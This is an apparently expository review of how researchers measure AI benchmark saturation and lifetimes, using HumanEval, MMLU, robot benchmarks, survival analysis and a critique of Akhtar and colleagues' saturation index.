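*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) tracked the best scores over time on 3,765 benchmarks, 2,447 in computer vision and 1,318 in language processing. The data came from Papers With Code, a public collection of results from research papers. Only about half of the benchmarks had results from at least three different dates.

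For each benchmark and each way of scoring it, Ott and colleagues drew a curve of the best score so far. They kept only curves with at least five entries over at least a year, which left 1,079 curves for 654 benchmarks. They then prepared each curve in three steps:

1. They filled the days between two records with the earlier record.
2. They rescaled the scores so that the lowest was 0 and the highest was 1.
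3. They resampled the curves so that all had the same length.

A self-organizing map, a type of neural network that groups similar shapes, sorted the curves into three clusters. Scores grew steadily in 460 curves (43%), came close to their highest value early and then barely moved in 378 (35%), and stayed flat for a long time before jumping in 241 (22%). Ott and colleagues concluded that many benchmarks, especially recent ones, quickly approach saturation or stagnation, and that progress often comes in unpredictable bursts.

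The preparation removes the final score and the time span, both of which are needed to date a benchmark's end. Every curve finishes at 1, so a benchmark whose scores stopped at 60% looks like one whose scores stopped at 99%. Every curve also has the same length, so a rise over two years looks like a rise over ten. The clusters therefore describe shapes and don't give lifetimes in months. Ott and colleagues name three possible causes of a flat curve: methods stopped improving, researchers lost interest, or scores reached the ceiling. The shape doesn't show which one applies. Akhtar and colleagues later criticized the study for describing saturation without a quantitative criterion.

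Ott and colleagues also calculated how much each new record contributed to a benchmark's progress:

share of the total gain = (new record − previous record) / (latest record − first record)

High scores on HumanEval include 37.7% for Codex-S in 2021, 88.4% for GPT-4 in an outside test in 2023, and 92.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 97.6% for o1-mini in 2024. GPT-4 contributed 85% of the total gain of 59.9 points, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 6% and o1-mini 9%. In 2023, the same calculation would have attributed 100% of the gain to GPT-4. The formula uses the latest record in place of the true ceiling, so a benchmark always looks complete on the day of the calculation.

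### Which event ends a benchmark's life

Other researchers have used simpler rules that each pick one event as the end of a benchmark's lifetime. The table applies these rules to HumanEval, counting from its release in July 2021. It uses scores for single programs and dates each score by the model's release.

| Event that ends the lifetime | When it happened to HumanEval | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|
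| Best model matches people | No measured human score | Unknown |
| Best score passes 80% | March 2023 (GPT-4, outside test) | 20 months |
| Best score passes 90% | May 2024 (GPT-4o) | 34 months |
| Best score passes 95% | September 2024 (o1-mini) | 38 months |
| Best score stops rising | April 2025 (o4-mini, 99.3%) | 45 months |
| OpenAI stops adding results to its public table | July 2025 | 4 years |
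| Developers of small models stop reporting it | Not yet | More than 5 years |
| Formal retirement | None known | More than 5 years |

The measured lifetime ranges from 20 months to more than five years, depending on the rule. Even under one rule, it can change with the choice of reported score. With OpenAI's own figure of 67% for GPT-4, HumanEval scores first pass 80% in 2024, about a year later than they otherwise would.

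**Human-level performance.** Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives each year's best score as a percentage of a human baseline, so 105% means a model scored 5% above the baseline. By early 2026, models had matched or passed the baseline on ImageNet (recognizing images), SuperGLUE (understanding English) and MMLU (exam questions in many subjects). *The Benchmark Ceiling* notes that models passed human performance on SuperGLUE within 18 months of its introduction.

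The rule can end a benchmark's lifetime while many of its tasks remain unsolved. In 2025, the best models came close to 100% of the human baseline on SWE-bench Verified while solving only about 80% of the tasks. Akhtar and colleagues point out that human baselines are also often missing or inconsistently measured. For HumanEval, Chen and colleagues wrote only that they expected a strong student to do better than Codex.

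*The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) uses a fixed score to define saturation, calling a benchmark saturated once a model reaches 80%. It collected official scores for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models on 52 benchmarks, and models had passed that mark on 27. Of the other 25, 15 came out in 2025, 8 in 2024 and 2 earlier. At most 37 of the benchmarks therefore date from before 2025, and 10 of those, or at least 27%, were still below 80%. These counts support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that models had passed nearly all benchmarks from before 2025.

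The 80% threshold is arbitrary, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) uses 90%. Raising the threshold to 90% adds about two years to MMLU's lifetime. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives MMLU scores of 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) lists 92.3% from a 2024 OpenAI source, which would cut the difference to about a year and a half. Lee puts the highest honest score at about 93% because about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so MMLU's lifetime would never end under a 95% threshold.

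**Ending a benchmark's life when scores stop rising** requires no fixed threshold, so this rule also works for benchmarks with a ceiling below 100%. But someone has to decide how long a pause counts as the end, and about a fifth of the curves that Ott and colleagues studied were flat before they jumped. *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (Yang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example from RoboTwin 2.0, a set of simulated tasks for two-armed robots. In its version with randomized scenes, the best average score stayed at 46% for more than a year after release, then rose to 76% between August and October 2026. A cutoff of twelve months without a new record would have ended this benchmark's life just before its fastest progress.

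*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* describes a related rule, under which a benchmark is saturated when the spread of scores among models from the same period falls to zero. The result depends on which models are compared, since a few small models can keep the spread wide after the strongest models' scores have converged.

Deveci and Ataman found that once a company's models score highly on a benchmark, the company tends to report it less often or drop it. Lee observed the same with MMLU, which AI companies had stopped reporting by April 2026. *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined technical reports for 117 models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only 4 had a HumanEval score, compared with 61 for AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and 47 for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The four HumanEval scores averaged about 83%, weighted by the models'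 general ability, so developers of the strongest models had apparently stopped reporting the benchmark.

Zhu and colleagues rank HumanEval 113th of 158 benchmarks on an index that combines how well a benchmark separates models, how much room it leaves for higher scores and how many capable models report it. Yet HumanEval gets a perfect mark on one part of the index, the share of model pairs whose scores differ by more than 2% of the range between the highest and lowest score. For these four models, 2% of the range is about 0.3 points, or half of one HumanEval problem, so any difference counts as a separation, although a difference of one or two problems is well within the noise. This measure can therefore make a benchmark that few developers report look better at separating models than it is.

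A formal retirement notice would give the clearest end date for a benchmark, but *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) found little guidance on when or how to issue one. It also found that companies have reasons to avoid retiring benchmarks, since they may lose a test on which their models look good, and a new benchmark breaks continuity with earlier scores. The paper proposes seven grounds for retirement, including saturation, leaked test data and errors in the answers, but sets no thresholds for them. It names HumanEval as an example of saturation.

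Under their proposal, a benchmark's creators would publish a report giving the reasons for retiring it, a timetable and possible replacements. A government agency or industry group could do this if the creators have abandoned the benchmark. OpenAI came close to giving such a notice in February 2026, when it dropped SWE-bench Verified 18 months after the benchmark's release. Its decision covered only its own reporting, so other companies could keep using the benchmark.

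### Lifetimes that researchers have reported

Yang, Goh and colleagues measured the lifetimes of robot benchmarks, not coding ones, in months. They rated the difficulty of tasks from four sets of simulated tasks and the ability of 44 robot-control systems on a single scale. They call a benchmark saturated when the best system has at least an even chance of success on 90% of the tasks.

| Benchmark | Released | Lifetime |
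|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | June 2023 | At most 12 months |
| SimplerEnv, Google Robot tasks | May 2024 | 7 months |
| SimplerEnv, WidowX tasks | May 2024 | 21 months |
| RoboTwin 2.0, clean scenes | June 2025 | Saturated at release |
| RoboTwin 2.0, randomized scenes | June 2025 | 16 months |
| RoboDojo | July 2026 | Unfinished, with a forecast of 14 months |

Yang, Goh and colleagues give lifetimes of 7 to 21 months for benchmarks that were hard at release. This range excludes the clean scenes of RoboTwin 2.0, which a model released two months before the benchmark had already saturated. Their rule also dates saturation early. It counts the randomized scenes as saturated at a best average score of 76%, when a better system could still gain 24 points. Under a 90% threshold, those scenes would not yet count as saturated.

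The *AI Index* gives two different estimates of benchmark lifetimes in the same chapter. According to the highlights, tests meant to stay hard for years are now saturated within months, but according to a later passage, harder tests often remain useful for "only a few years". The highlights support the faster pace with a gain of 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions in many subjects. But Lee puts the best score there at 44.7% in April 2026, up from 13.4% at release in early 2025, so the benchmark was still less than half solved after more than a year.

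The host of Epoch AI's podcast also estimated that most benchmarks last months and very good ones last a year or two. This was his opening premise for a discussion, not the result of a count. Adamczewski gave the example of MirrorCode, his benchmark in which models have to rebuild existing programs without seeing their code. He had expected it to be very hard, but models could already do many of the early tasks before its release.

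Burnham's example of a durable benchmark is GPQA, released in late 2023, which he estimates lasted about two years. He credits the effort put into it, with several experts reviewing each question and specialists in other fields trying to answer it. GPQA scores jumped when OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, but still had room to improve. The same model saturated some mathematics benchmarks designed to be hard.

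The rules differ less on GPQA than on HumanEval. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* reports a best score of 38.8% at release and 79.7% in early 2025. OpenAI's o3 scored 83.4% by mid-2025, so GPQA's lifetime by the 80% rule was about a year and a half. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* called GPQA clearly saturated.

### Benchmarks that are still in use

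Averaging the lifetimes of only the benchmarks that models have exhausted underestimates how long benchmarks last, because it leaves out those that are still informative. A benchmark that still separates the strongest models after 18 months has a lifetime of at least 18 months, but nobody knows how much longer it will last. Statisticians call such a lifetime right-censored.

The bias is largest for recent benchmarks. By December 2026, a benchmark released in January 2025 can have a finished lifetime only if it lasted less than two years. The finished lifetimes of 2025 benchmarks will therefore all be short at that point, even if most of those benchmarks eventually last five years. Some of the apparent trend towards shorter lifetimes may come from this bias.

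Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, measured how long scientists keep using a language model, defining its lifespan as the time for which yearly use stays above half its peak. Each later release year was associated with a 23% shorter lifespan. Trišović left out models whose use was still rising, because their peak was unknown. Among recent models, these are the most likely to last, so excluding them could exaggerate the decline. The effect was probably small, since 57 of the 62 models remained in the analysis. The same definition could measure how long developers keep reporting a benchmark.

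Survival analysis models the time until an event when that event hasn't yet happened in every case (Wang, Li and Reddy, 2017, *Machine Learning for Survival Analysis*). The usual first step is the Kaplan-Meier estimate. Each time a benchmark ends, the method multiplies the estimated share of survivors by the fraction of benchmarks under observation just before that time that did not end.

Suppose three benchmarks saturated after 6, 12 and 24 months, and two others were still informative when last checked, at 18 and 30 months.

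| Month | Under observation just before | Exhausted | Estimated share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 = 80% |
| 12 | 4 | 1 | 80% × 3/4 = 60% |
| 24 | 2 | 1 | 60% × 1/2 = 30% |

The benchmark last checked at 18 months counts as a survivor at months 6 and 12, then drops out of the calculation. The estimated share of surviving benchmarks falls below half at month 24, so the median lifetime is 24 months. The average of the three finished lifetimes is 14 months.

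For the six robot lifetimes above, counting LIBERO as 12 months and RoboDojo as unfinished after 4 months, the same method gives a median of 12 months. The median of the five finished lifetimes is the same, because RoboDojo is too recent to change it. Six values are too few for a firm estimate, especially since four of them come from two benchmarks, each split in half.

A second method, the Cox model, estimates how a benchmark's features change its hazard, the chance that it ends now given that it has lasted this long. *Two Approaches to Survival Analysis of Open Source Python Projects* (2022) uses both methods to study when programmers abandon software projects, and counts projects that are still active as unfinished. For benchmarks, a Cox model could test whether private tests, more problems or an earlier release date are associated with a longer lifetime.

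Nobody appears to have published a survival analysis of AI benchmarks. Akhtar and colleagues list studies of leaderboards over time as future work. Researchers would first have to choose one of the end dates above, since survival methods don't determine which event matters. The standard estimate also assumes that benchmarks drop out of observation for reasons unrelated to how close they are to their end. That is doubtful, because developers tend to stop testing models on a benchmark when its scores get high.

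### Famous benchmarks and missing models

Survival analysis doesn't correct for how the benchmarks were chosen. Ott and colleagues could draw a curve for only 654 of their 3,765 benchmarks, or 17%, because the rest had too few results. Among language datasets with first results in 2018, the most popular 22% appeared in as many papers as all the others combined. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that their selection of 60 benchmarks may also favour widely used ones.

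Studying mostly famous benchmarks could bias lifetime estimates in either direction. Many developers tune their models on famous benchmarks, which may saturate them sooner. But a benchmark usually has to stay informative for a while to become famous. One that models solve at release may never attract enough results to appear in a study, and leaving out such benchmarks would make the typical lifetime look longer than it is.

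Leaderboards also lack scores for models that nobody tested or whose results nobody submitted. To estimate how many records Papers With Code missed, Ott and colleagues found 7,595 papers that introduced or cited any of 20 randomly chosen datasets. They read 365 and found 14 with a record score, which implies about 291 in total. Papers With Code contained 95, or about a third. Because the estimate rests on 14 papers, the true share could be from about a fifth to two thirds. A missing record can make a benchmark's scores seem to rise later than they did, or to have stopped rising.

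The forecast for RoboDojo has the same gap. Yang, Goh and colleagues expect it to saturate around September 2027, based on the progress of the systems they analyzed, the best of which scores 42%. Anthropic reports 65% for Claude Fable 5.2 but gives no results for individual tasks, so the forecast could not include that model. RoboDojo may therefore saturate well before September 2027.

Missing scores from 2026 matter little for HumanEval, since the best model in 2025 had only about one problem left to solve. They matter more for harder successors such as HumanEval Pro and MHPP, whose scores given earlier date from 2024. Without tests of newer models, it is unclear whether either benchmark still separates the strongest models.

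## 2026: The saturation index and the study of 60 benchmarks

The rules in the previous section date a benchmark's end from its best score or from what developers report. Neither shows whether the strongest models still differ by more than noise. Akhtar and colleagues built an index to measure this and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. They calculated it for 60 text benchmarks, including HumanEval, and looked for features associated with a high value. The index describes a benchmark's condition on one date, but a series of values over time could give its lifetime.

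### How the index works

The calculation needs the benchmark's number of problems, n, and the scores of the five best models on a public leaderboard, written as fractions:

1. Subtract the fifth-best score, s5, from the best score, s1.
2. Estimate the standard error of each of these two scores. The usual formula is √(s(1 − s) / n), but Akhtar and colleagues replace n with its square root, which makes the standard error larger.
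3. Square the two standard errors, add them and take the square root. This gives the standard error of the gap.
4. Divide the gap by its standard error. The result, R, is the gap in units of estimated noise.
5. Calculate the index as exp(−R²), which is the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power −R².

If the first and fifth models have the same score, R is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap grows relative to the noise, the index falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues use the top five models because most of their benchmarks have scores for only about five to seven recent strong models. Using fewer would make the index less stable, and using more would include older or weaker models.

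The paper plots HumanEval's index in a chart but does not give the number in its text, so the scores in this example are illustrative. Suppose the best model solves 99.4% of HumanEval and the fifth-best 97.0%, which is 163 and 159 of the 164 problems. The square root of 164 is 12.8, so the formula treats HumanEval as if it had about 13 problems. The standard error of the gap is

√((0.994 × 0.006 + 0.970 × 0.030) / 12.8) = 0.052, or 5.2 points.

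R is therefore 2.4 / 5.2 = 0.46, and the index is exp(−0.46²) = 0.81.

Akhtar and colleagues sort the values into five categories. The last column gives the values of R that correspond to each one.

| Category | Index | R |
|---|---|---|
| Very high saturation | 0.9 or more | up to 0.32 |
| High | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.32 to 0.60 |
| Moderate | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.60 to 1.10 |
| Low | 0.01 to 0.3 | 1.10 to 2.15 |
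| Very low | below 0.01 | above 2.15 |

HumanEval's index of 0.81 is in the "high" category. This does not mean an 81% chance that the benchmark is saturated, because exp(−R²) is a convenient curve, not a probability. In the late 2024 comparison by Yu, Zhao and colleagues, the best HumanEval score was 97.6% and the fifth-best was 90.2%. Those scores give an R of 0.79 and an index of 0.53, or "moderate". Between the two sets of scores, the fifth-best score rose more than the best one, which is the change a rise in the index is meant to show.

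The formula suits scores that are simple averages over a fixed set of questions. In their February 2026 preprint, Akhtar and colleagues listed pass@k among the scores it covers, but in the conference version they recommend estimating the noise in pass@k separately, for example from repeated runs. A pass@1 score based on one program per problem is the share of problems solved, so the formula fits it but leaves out variation between runs.

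### Which benchmarks the study covers

Akhtar and colleagues began with 61 reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and other developers published about their models between January 2022 and November 2025. They found 190 benchmarks in these reports and kept those that appeared in at least five reports, had public documentation and a clear scoring procedure, consisted only of text, and had a reasonably current leaderboard with several models. They added two benchmarks from a separate search of highly cited papers.

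They then added benchmarks to fill gaps, such as multilingual ones, so that each planned comparison would have enough cases. Because the 60 were chosen for balance rather than sampled at random, a figure such as "half of benchmarks are saturated" applies only to this set. The benchmarks range in age from 1 to 114 months and in size from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand.

Six of the 60 benchmarks involve writing code or working at a command line: HumanEval, LiveCodeBench, MultiPL-E, SWE-bench and two versions of Terminal-Bench. MBPP is not in the final list. One table in the February preprint includes MBPP and VizWiz, a set of questions about photographs, but another table in the same preprint and the list in the conference paper have the language-understanding test GLUE and the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath instead. MBPP's problems are included only through MultiPL-E.

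Twenty-three researchers recorded 14 properties of each benchmark, such as its release date, number of questions, languages, answer format and known faults. One person filled in the entries for a benchmark, a second reviewed them, and the lead researchers checked the whole set for consistency. They used these properties to test six hypotheses about what makes a benchmark saturate: public test questions, English-only content, questions that people did not write, a closed answer format such as multiple choice, age and popularity, and questions built from templates.

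### What the study found

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, and 14 of those had 0.9 or more. Older benchmarks tended to have a higher index. The mean was 0.51 for benchmarks released within the past 24 months, 0.52 for those 24 to 60 months old and 0.60 for those older than 60 months. The share with a high or very high index rose from 42.9% in the youngest group to 54.5% in the oldest.

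This trend was not statistically significant. The 54.5% is 12 of 22 benchmarks, so the difference between the oldest and youngest groups comes to two or three benchmarks. The rise in the mean index is also small compared with the spread within each group.

Popularity did not explain much either. Highly cited benchmarks had higher indices, but they also tend to be older. After adjusting for age, the correlation between citations and the index was 0.22 and not significant (p = 0.12). The correlation between the index and the number of developer reports that mention a benchmark was 0.05.

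The other comparisons gave these results:

| Feature | Benchmarks in each group | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | 52 public, 8 private | No meaningful difference |
| Language | 44 English-only, 16 multilingual | English-only more often saturated, but 16 months older on average |
| Authorship | 24 by experts, 18 by crowdworkers, 13 by people and software, 5 fully synthetic | Crowdworkers' benchmarks more often saturated, but also older |
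| Answer format | 28 closed, 31 open-ended | No meaningful difference |
| Templates | 14 with, 46 without | No significant difference (p = 0.10) |
| Known faults | 40 with, 20 without | Faulty ones more often saturated, but 21 months older on average |

The result on private tests has drawn the most emphasis. In slides from June 2026, Akhtar and colleagues list private test sets among the myths about what prevents saturation. Eight private benchmarks are too few for such a firm conclusion. If half of them were saturated, the margin of error on that share would be about 35 percentage points, so private tests could offer substantial protection that a sample this small would not reveal. The finding supports the narrower claim that keeping a test private does not by itself guarantee a long life, which makes sense because a private test can still be too easy or too short.

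The evidence that expert-written benchmarks saturate less is also weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Akhtar and colleagues found that these benchmarks had lower saturation than others of comparable age. They name two expert-designed benchmarks that have long stayed unsaturated, ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. But the groups differ significantly in age, and HumanEval saturated even though OpenAI's engineers and researchers wrote it.

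To separate the effects of the features, the researchers fitted a regression, a formula that predicts the index from all of them at once. Age and test size had the most consistent effects. Private tests, answer format and templates had no reliable effect. The formula accounted for 88% of the variation in the index.

The 88% describes how closely the formula fits the 60 benchmarks used to derive it, not how accurate it is on new ones. The published chart of the regression has 20 terms, or one adjustable number for every three benchmarks. With so many terms, a formula can fit its data quite closely even if some of the effects are accidental.

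### Why larger tests get a lower index

Part of the effect of test size comes from the formula. For the same scores, a larger n gives a smaller standard error, a larger R and a lower index. Quadrupling the number of problems doubles R², which squares the index. If HumanEval had 656 problems instead of 164 and the top models had the same percentage scores, its index would fall from 0.81 to 0.66, and its category would change from "high" to "moderate".

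Larger tests separate models better, so the formula reasonably gives them a lower saturation index. But a regression that finds lower indices for larger tests then mostly reflects the formula itself. That result would be a discovery only if larger benchmarks also kept wider gaps between the top models' scores, which the index alone cannot show. Age is the only consistent predictor that is not part of the formula.

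The square root weakens this dependence. Akhtar and colleagues introduced it because a few benchmarks in their set are very large. With the full n, those benchmarks would have tiny standard errors, and even a trivial gap between the top models would make them look unsaturated.

The square root has no statistical derivation, however. It treats a test of 1,000 questions as if it had only about 32. One could defend it on practical grounds, because leaderboard scores contain errors that do not shrink as a test gets longer. For example, two evaluations of GPT-4 on HumanEval differed by more than 20 points, probably because of the set-up. A larger standard error roughly allows for such differences, but nothing suggests that they shrink with the fourth root of the number of questions, as the formula implies.

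With the full n of 164, the standard error of the gap in the HumanEval example shrinks from 5.2 to 1.5 points, R rises to 1.64, and the index drops to 0.07, which changes the rating from "high saturation" to "low saturation" for the same scores. If the formula ignores the number of problems altogether, the index is 0.98, or "very high".

The researchers tested the effect of their settings on all 60 benchmarks. They compared the order in which each version ranks the benchmarks, using Spearman's correlation (1 means the same order), and counted how many benchmarks stayed in the same category:

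| Change to the default settings | Correlation of rankings | Benchmarks in the same category |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between first and third model | 0.92 | 29 of 60 (48.3%) |
| Number of questions ignored | 0.88 | 14 of 60 (23.3%) |
| Full number of questions | 0.92 | 11 of 60 (18.3%) |

They reasonably conclude from the correlations that the order of the benchmarks is stable, but at least half of the benchmarks change category under each alternative. The count of 14 in the second row equals the number of benchmarks rated "very high" by default. Without n, nearly every benchmark probably lands in that top category, so only those 14 keep their category.

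The count of 29 saturated benchmarks therefore depends on using the square root. The paper gives enough detail to recalculate the indices of five benchmarks with the full number of questions: Math-500 (500 competition problems), LiveBench, LiveCodeBench, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and Humanity's Last Exam. The table also includes the illustrative HumanEval example.

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap, first to fifth (points) | Default R | Default index | R with full n | Index with full n |
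|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.11 | 0.99, very high | 0.60 | 0.70, high |
| Math-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.92, very high | 1.40 | 0.14, low |
| HumanEval (illustrative) | 164 | 2.4 | 0.46 | 0.81, high | 1.64 | 0.07, low |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.51 | 0.77, high | 2.88 | below 0.001, very low |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.78 | 0.55, moderate | 4.15 | below 0.001, very low |
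| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 1.23 | 0.22, low | 8.70 | below 0.001, very low |

Three of the five published cases count as saturated by default, but only LiveBench does with the full n, and only narrowly. The paper reports that most changes of category are to a neighbouring one, but of these five, only LiveBench and Humanity's Last Exam move by a single step. TruthfulQA moves by two, and Math-500 and LiveCodeBench by three.

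### Two benchmarks that keep changing

LiveBench and LiveCodeBench regularly get new questions to keep ahead of contamination. LiveBench nevertheless has the highest index of the five published cases, with its top models about one point apart at around 79%. Akhtar and colleagues interpret this as stagnation, since a fifth of the questions remain unsolved. On LiveCodeBench, the top five models are 3.9 points apart. The researchers take its index of 0.77 as a sign that even a regularly renewed benchmark can saturate if it measures too coarsely.

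This interpretation of LiveCodeBench depends on the square root. With the usual standard error, the gap between its best and fifth-best models is 2.9 times the noise, so the benchmark can still distinguish them. LiveBench's top models are too close to distinguish under either calculation.

These cases don't fit well with the paper's advice to update benchmarks regularly. Akhtar and colleagues argue that benchmarks with changing questions are harder to optimize for. They give three examples of designs that resist saturation: Dynabench, where people keep writing questions that current models fail; BIG-Bench, a collection of hundreds of tasks; and holistic evaluation, which scores models in many ways at once. None of the three is among the 60 benchmarks, and the researchers excluded BIG-Bench because it lacked enough leaderboard data. The advice may be sound, but it comes from general reasoning,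 not the study's results.

### Closeness to the ceiling

Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as the ceiling, so the index measures how close the top models are to each other rather than to the maximum possible score.

The level of the scores affects the index through the standard error, which makes a half-solved benchmark look more saturated than an almost completely solved one with the same gap between its top models. The term s(1 − s) is largest at 50% and shrinks towards 100%, so the same gap counts for less when the scores are in the middle. Math-500's top models score between 98.2% and 99.2%, which gives an index of 0.92. If the top models scored between 49.5% and 50.5% on a test of the same size, the index would be 0.996.

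The index therefore can't distinguish saturation from stagnation, and the count of 29 includes both. The distinction hardly matters to a developer who only wants to know whether a benchmark can rank today's best models, but it does matter for measuring lifetimes, because a stagnated benchmark may become useful again.

Reporting the saturation index next to the best score would remove much of the ambiguity. Readers could then distinguish a benchmark with an index of 0.99 and a best score of 79% from one with an index of 0.92 and a best score of 99%. The highest achievable score would still be uncertain, since 79% might be close to the maximum if many questions are faulty.

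### What counts as a real difference

By the study's criterion, the top models are statistically similar if the gap is at most 1.96 times its standard error (R ≤ 1.96), which corresponds to an index of 0.02 or higher. Every benchmark with an index above 0.02 therefore fails to separate its first and fifth models by that criterion, including nearly all those with "low" or "moderate" saturation. The count of 29 uses a much stricter cut-off of 0.7, at which the gap is only 0.6 standard errors.

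Akhtar and colleagues write that Humanity's Last Exam keeps strong power to separate models, with an R of 1.23, but its 11.4-point gap is smaller than the 18 points their criterion would require. They also describe TruthfulQA's 6.7-point gap as larger than the evaluation uncertainty, although their table lists a standard error of 8.6 points.

The criterion is misleading here because the square root has inflated the noise. With the usual standard error, Humanity's Last Exam has an R of 8.7, so its best model is clearly better than its fifth. Its "low saturation" label is right, but the default calculation hides the reason. HumanEval has the opposite problem. With the full n, its index of 0.07 means "low saturation", yet its R of 1.64 is below 1.96, and the four-problem gap is too small for the sign test to detect. The categories give sensible answers for these two benchmarks only when combined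 with the inflated noise, so they can't be treated as the result of a significance test.

Even 1.96 is too low a threshold, because it applies to two models chosen in advance, whereas the index compares the highest and lowest of five scores. If five models were equally good and their errors were independent, chance alone would produce an average gap between the highest and lowest of about 1.64 times the standard error of a difference, the same as R in the HumanEval example with the full n. The gap would have to exceed about 2.73 times that standard error to be significant at the usual 5% level.

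Two features of real leaderboards complicate this comparison. Models answer the same questions, so their errors are correlated and smaller gaps can be meaningful. The five models are also the highest scorers on a longer list, and the top five of many equally capable models score closer together than five picked at random. A paired test, as described earlier, would account for the shared questions, but it requires every model's results on every question, and most leaderboards publish only totals.

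### One snapshot does not measure a lifetime

The index uses a leaderboard's scores on the day of calculation, so an old benchmark with an index of 0.8 may have saturated last month or five years ago. The study compares the index across benchmarks of different ages and does not track individual benchmarks over time.

About 43% of the youngest benchmarks and 55% of the oldest are saturated. The age groups probably contain different kinds of benchmark, so these figures are a poor measure of lifetimes. The youngest include hard tests on which current models have stagnated, and some old leaderboards may have no scores from recent models. If the figures did measure lifetimes, two in five benchmarks would be exhausted within their first two years and only about one in nine during the years that follow, which would be strange.

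Saturation is also reversible. In the June 2026 slides, Akhtar and colleagues mention the first version of ARC-AGI as a benchmark where models had clustered below the ceiling until a new kind of model scored higher. A saturation index for ARC-AGI would have risen and then fallen. Deriving a lifetime from the index therefore requires deciding how long it must stay high before the benchmark counts as finished.

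Measuring lifetimes also requires a series of index values for each benchmark. *Benchmark Saturation*, the code that accompanies the study by the EvalEval research coalition, calculates the index over time for 14 benchmarks from two leaderboards. These include MMLU, GPQA and TruthfulQA, but not HumanEval or any other coding benchmark. The code's stated aim is to separate benchmarks that saturate quickly from those that saturate slowly. If the dates when benchmarks crossed a threshold were known, survival analysis could use such series to estimate lifetimes.

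The two sets of HumanEval scores used earlier give a short series of index values, 0.53 for late 2024 and 0.81 for the later, illustrative case. A threshold of 0.7 would put HumanEval's end after late 2024, while the rule of passing 90% puts it in May 2024. Including the assisted system LLMDebugger, which scored 98.2% with GPT-4o, would have changed both the gap at the top of the leaderboard and the index.

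Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge several of these problems. Leaderboards may omit new models, report scores selectively, or use different prompts and scoring rules for the same benchmark. They chose leaderboards that were prominent, recent and careful about checking results, but say inconsistencies remain. They also treat a benchmark's properties as fixed, although its makers may replace questions or change the scoring. Scores from pairwise votes or from a model acting as judge would need their own noise estimates.

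They call for studies of what happens to a plateau after a major advance in models. In their slides, they also propose a live index that would monitor benchmarks as new scores arrive. They point out that the quality of the leaderboard data would limit the index.

### How others have used the index

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) applies the index to a different question, whether some tasks have a ceiling that no model can pass. It defines this ceiling as the share of uncertainty about the correct output that the input can remove. The ceiling is 100% for a program with a complete specification, but lower for a short story, because part of what makes a story good depends on the reader, and the prompt doesn't describe the reader.

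Majumdar took the benchmarks on code, mathematics and question answering from Akhtar and colleagues' data and added seven writing benchmarks. Six of these had high saturation, but most of the six had best scores well below the maximum, while the saturated mathematics benchmarks had nearly perfect best scores. Majumdar interprets the low plateau in writing as a sign of a lasting limit.

The index can't support that conclusion by itself, because the formula gives the same value for what Akhtar and colleagues would call stagnation, which a better model might end. Graders also usually score writing on a scale instead of marking it right or wrong, while the formula for the standard error assumes shares of correct answers. Majumdar applies that formula to the writing scores without a separate noise estimate, although Akhtar and colleagues list judge-based scores among those that need one. A benchmark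 with few questions also gets a high index more easily.

*Measuring the Ruler*, by Schmon, argues that a benchmark supports a claim about a system's skill only if someone has checked, for that particular system, that the benchmark measures the skill. Two models with the same score may have had very different training, so the same score can justify different conclusions about them. Schmon therefore treats saturation as evidence about whether the benchmark still measures the skill, and not only as a sign that harder tests are needed. The paper's examples include HumanEval, MMLU and GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems).

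No version of the index can distinguish a pass by Codex in 2021, when HumanEval's problems were new, from a pass by a later model that may have trained on them. Schmon proposes that papers on benchmarks include a short report on whether scores still reflect skill for new systems. A developer could then see from an index of 0.81 that HumanEval no longer ranks the best models, and use the report to help judge whether that is because they have mastered the task.

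## 2025 to 2026: Measures that do not depend on one benchmark's maximum

The saturation index can show that HumanEval no longer ranks the best models, but not how much models have improved since. To measure that, researchers combine many benchmarks into one scale or rate tasks by how long people take to complete them. They also study qualities other than accuracy, such as cost and reliability, and design tests that saturate more slowly.

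### One scale for many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single number for general capability, based on its scores on many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The formula resembles the Rasch model, but it predicts the average score on a whole benchmark instead of the result on one problem, and each benchmark has its own slope.

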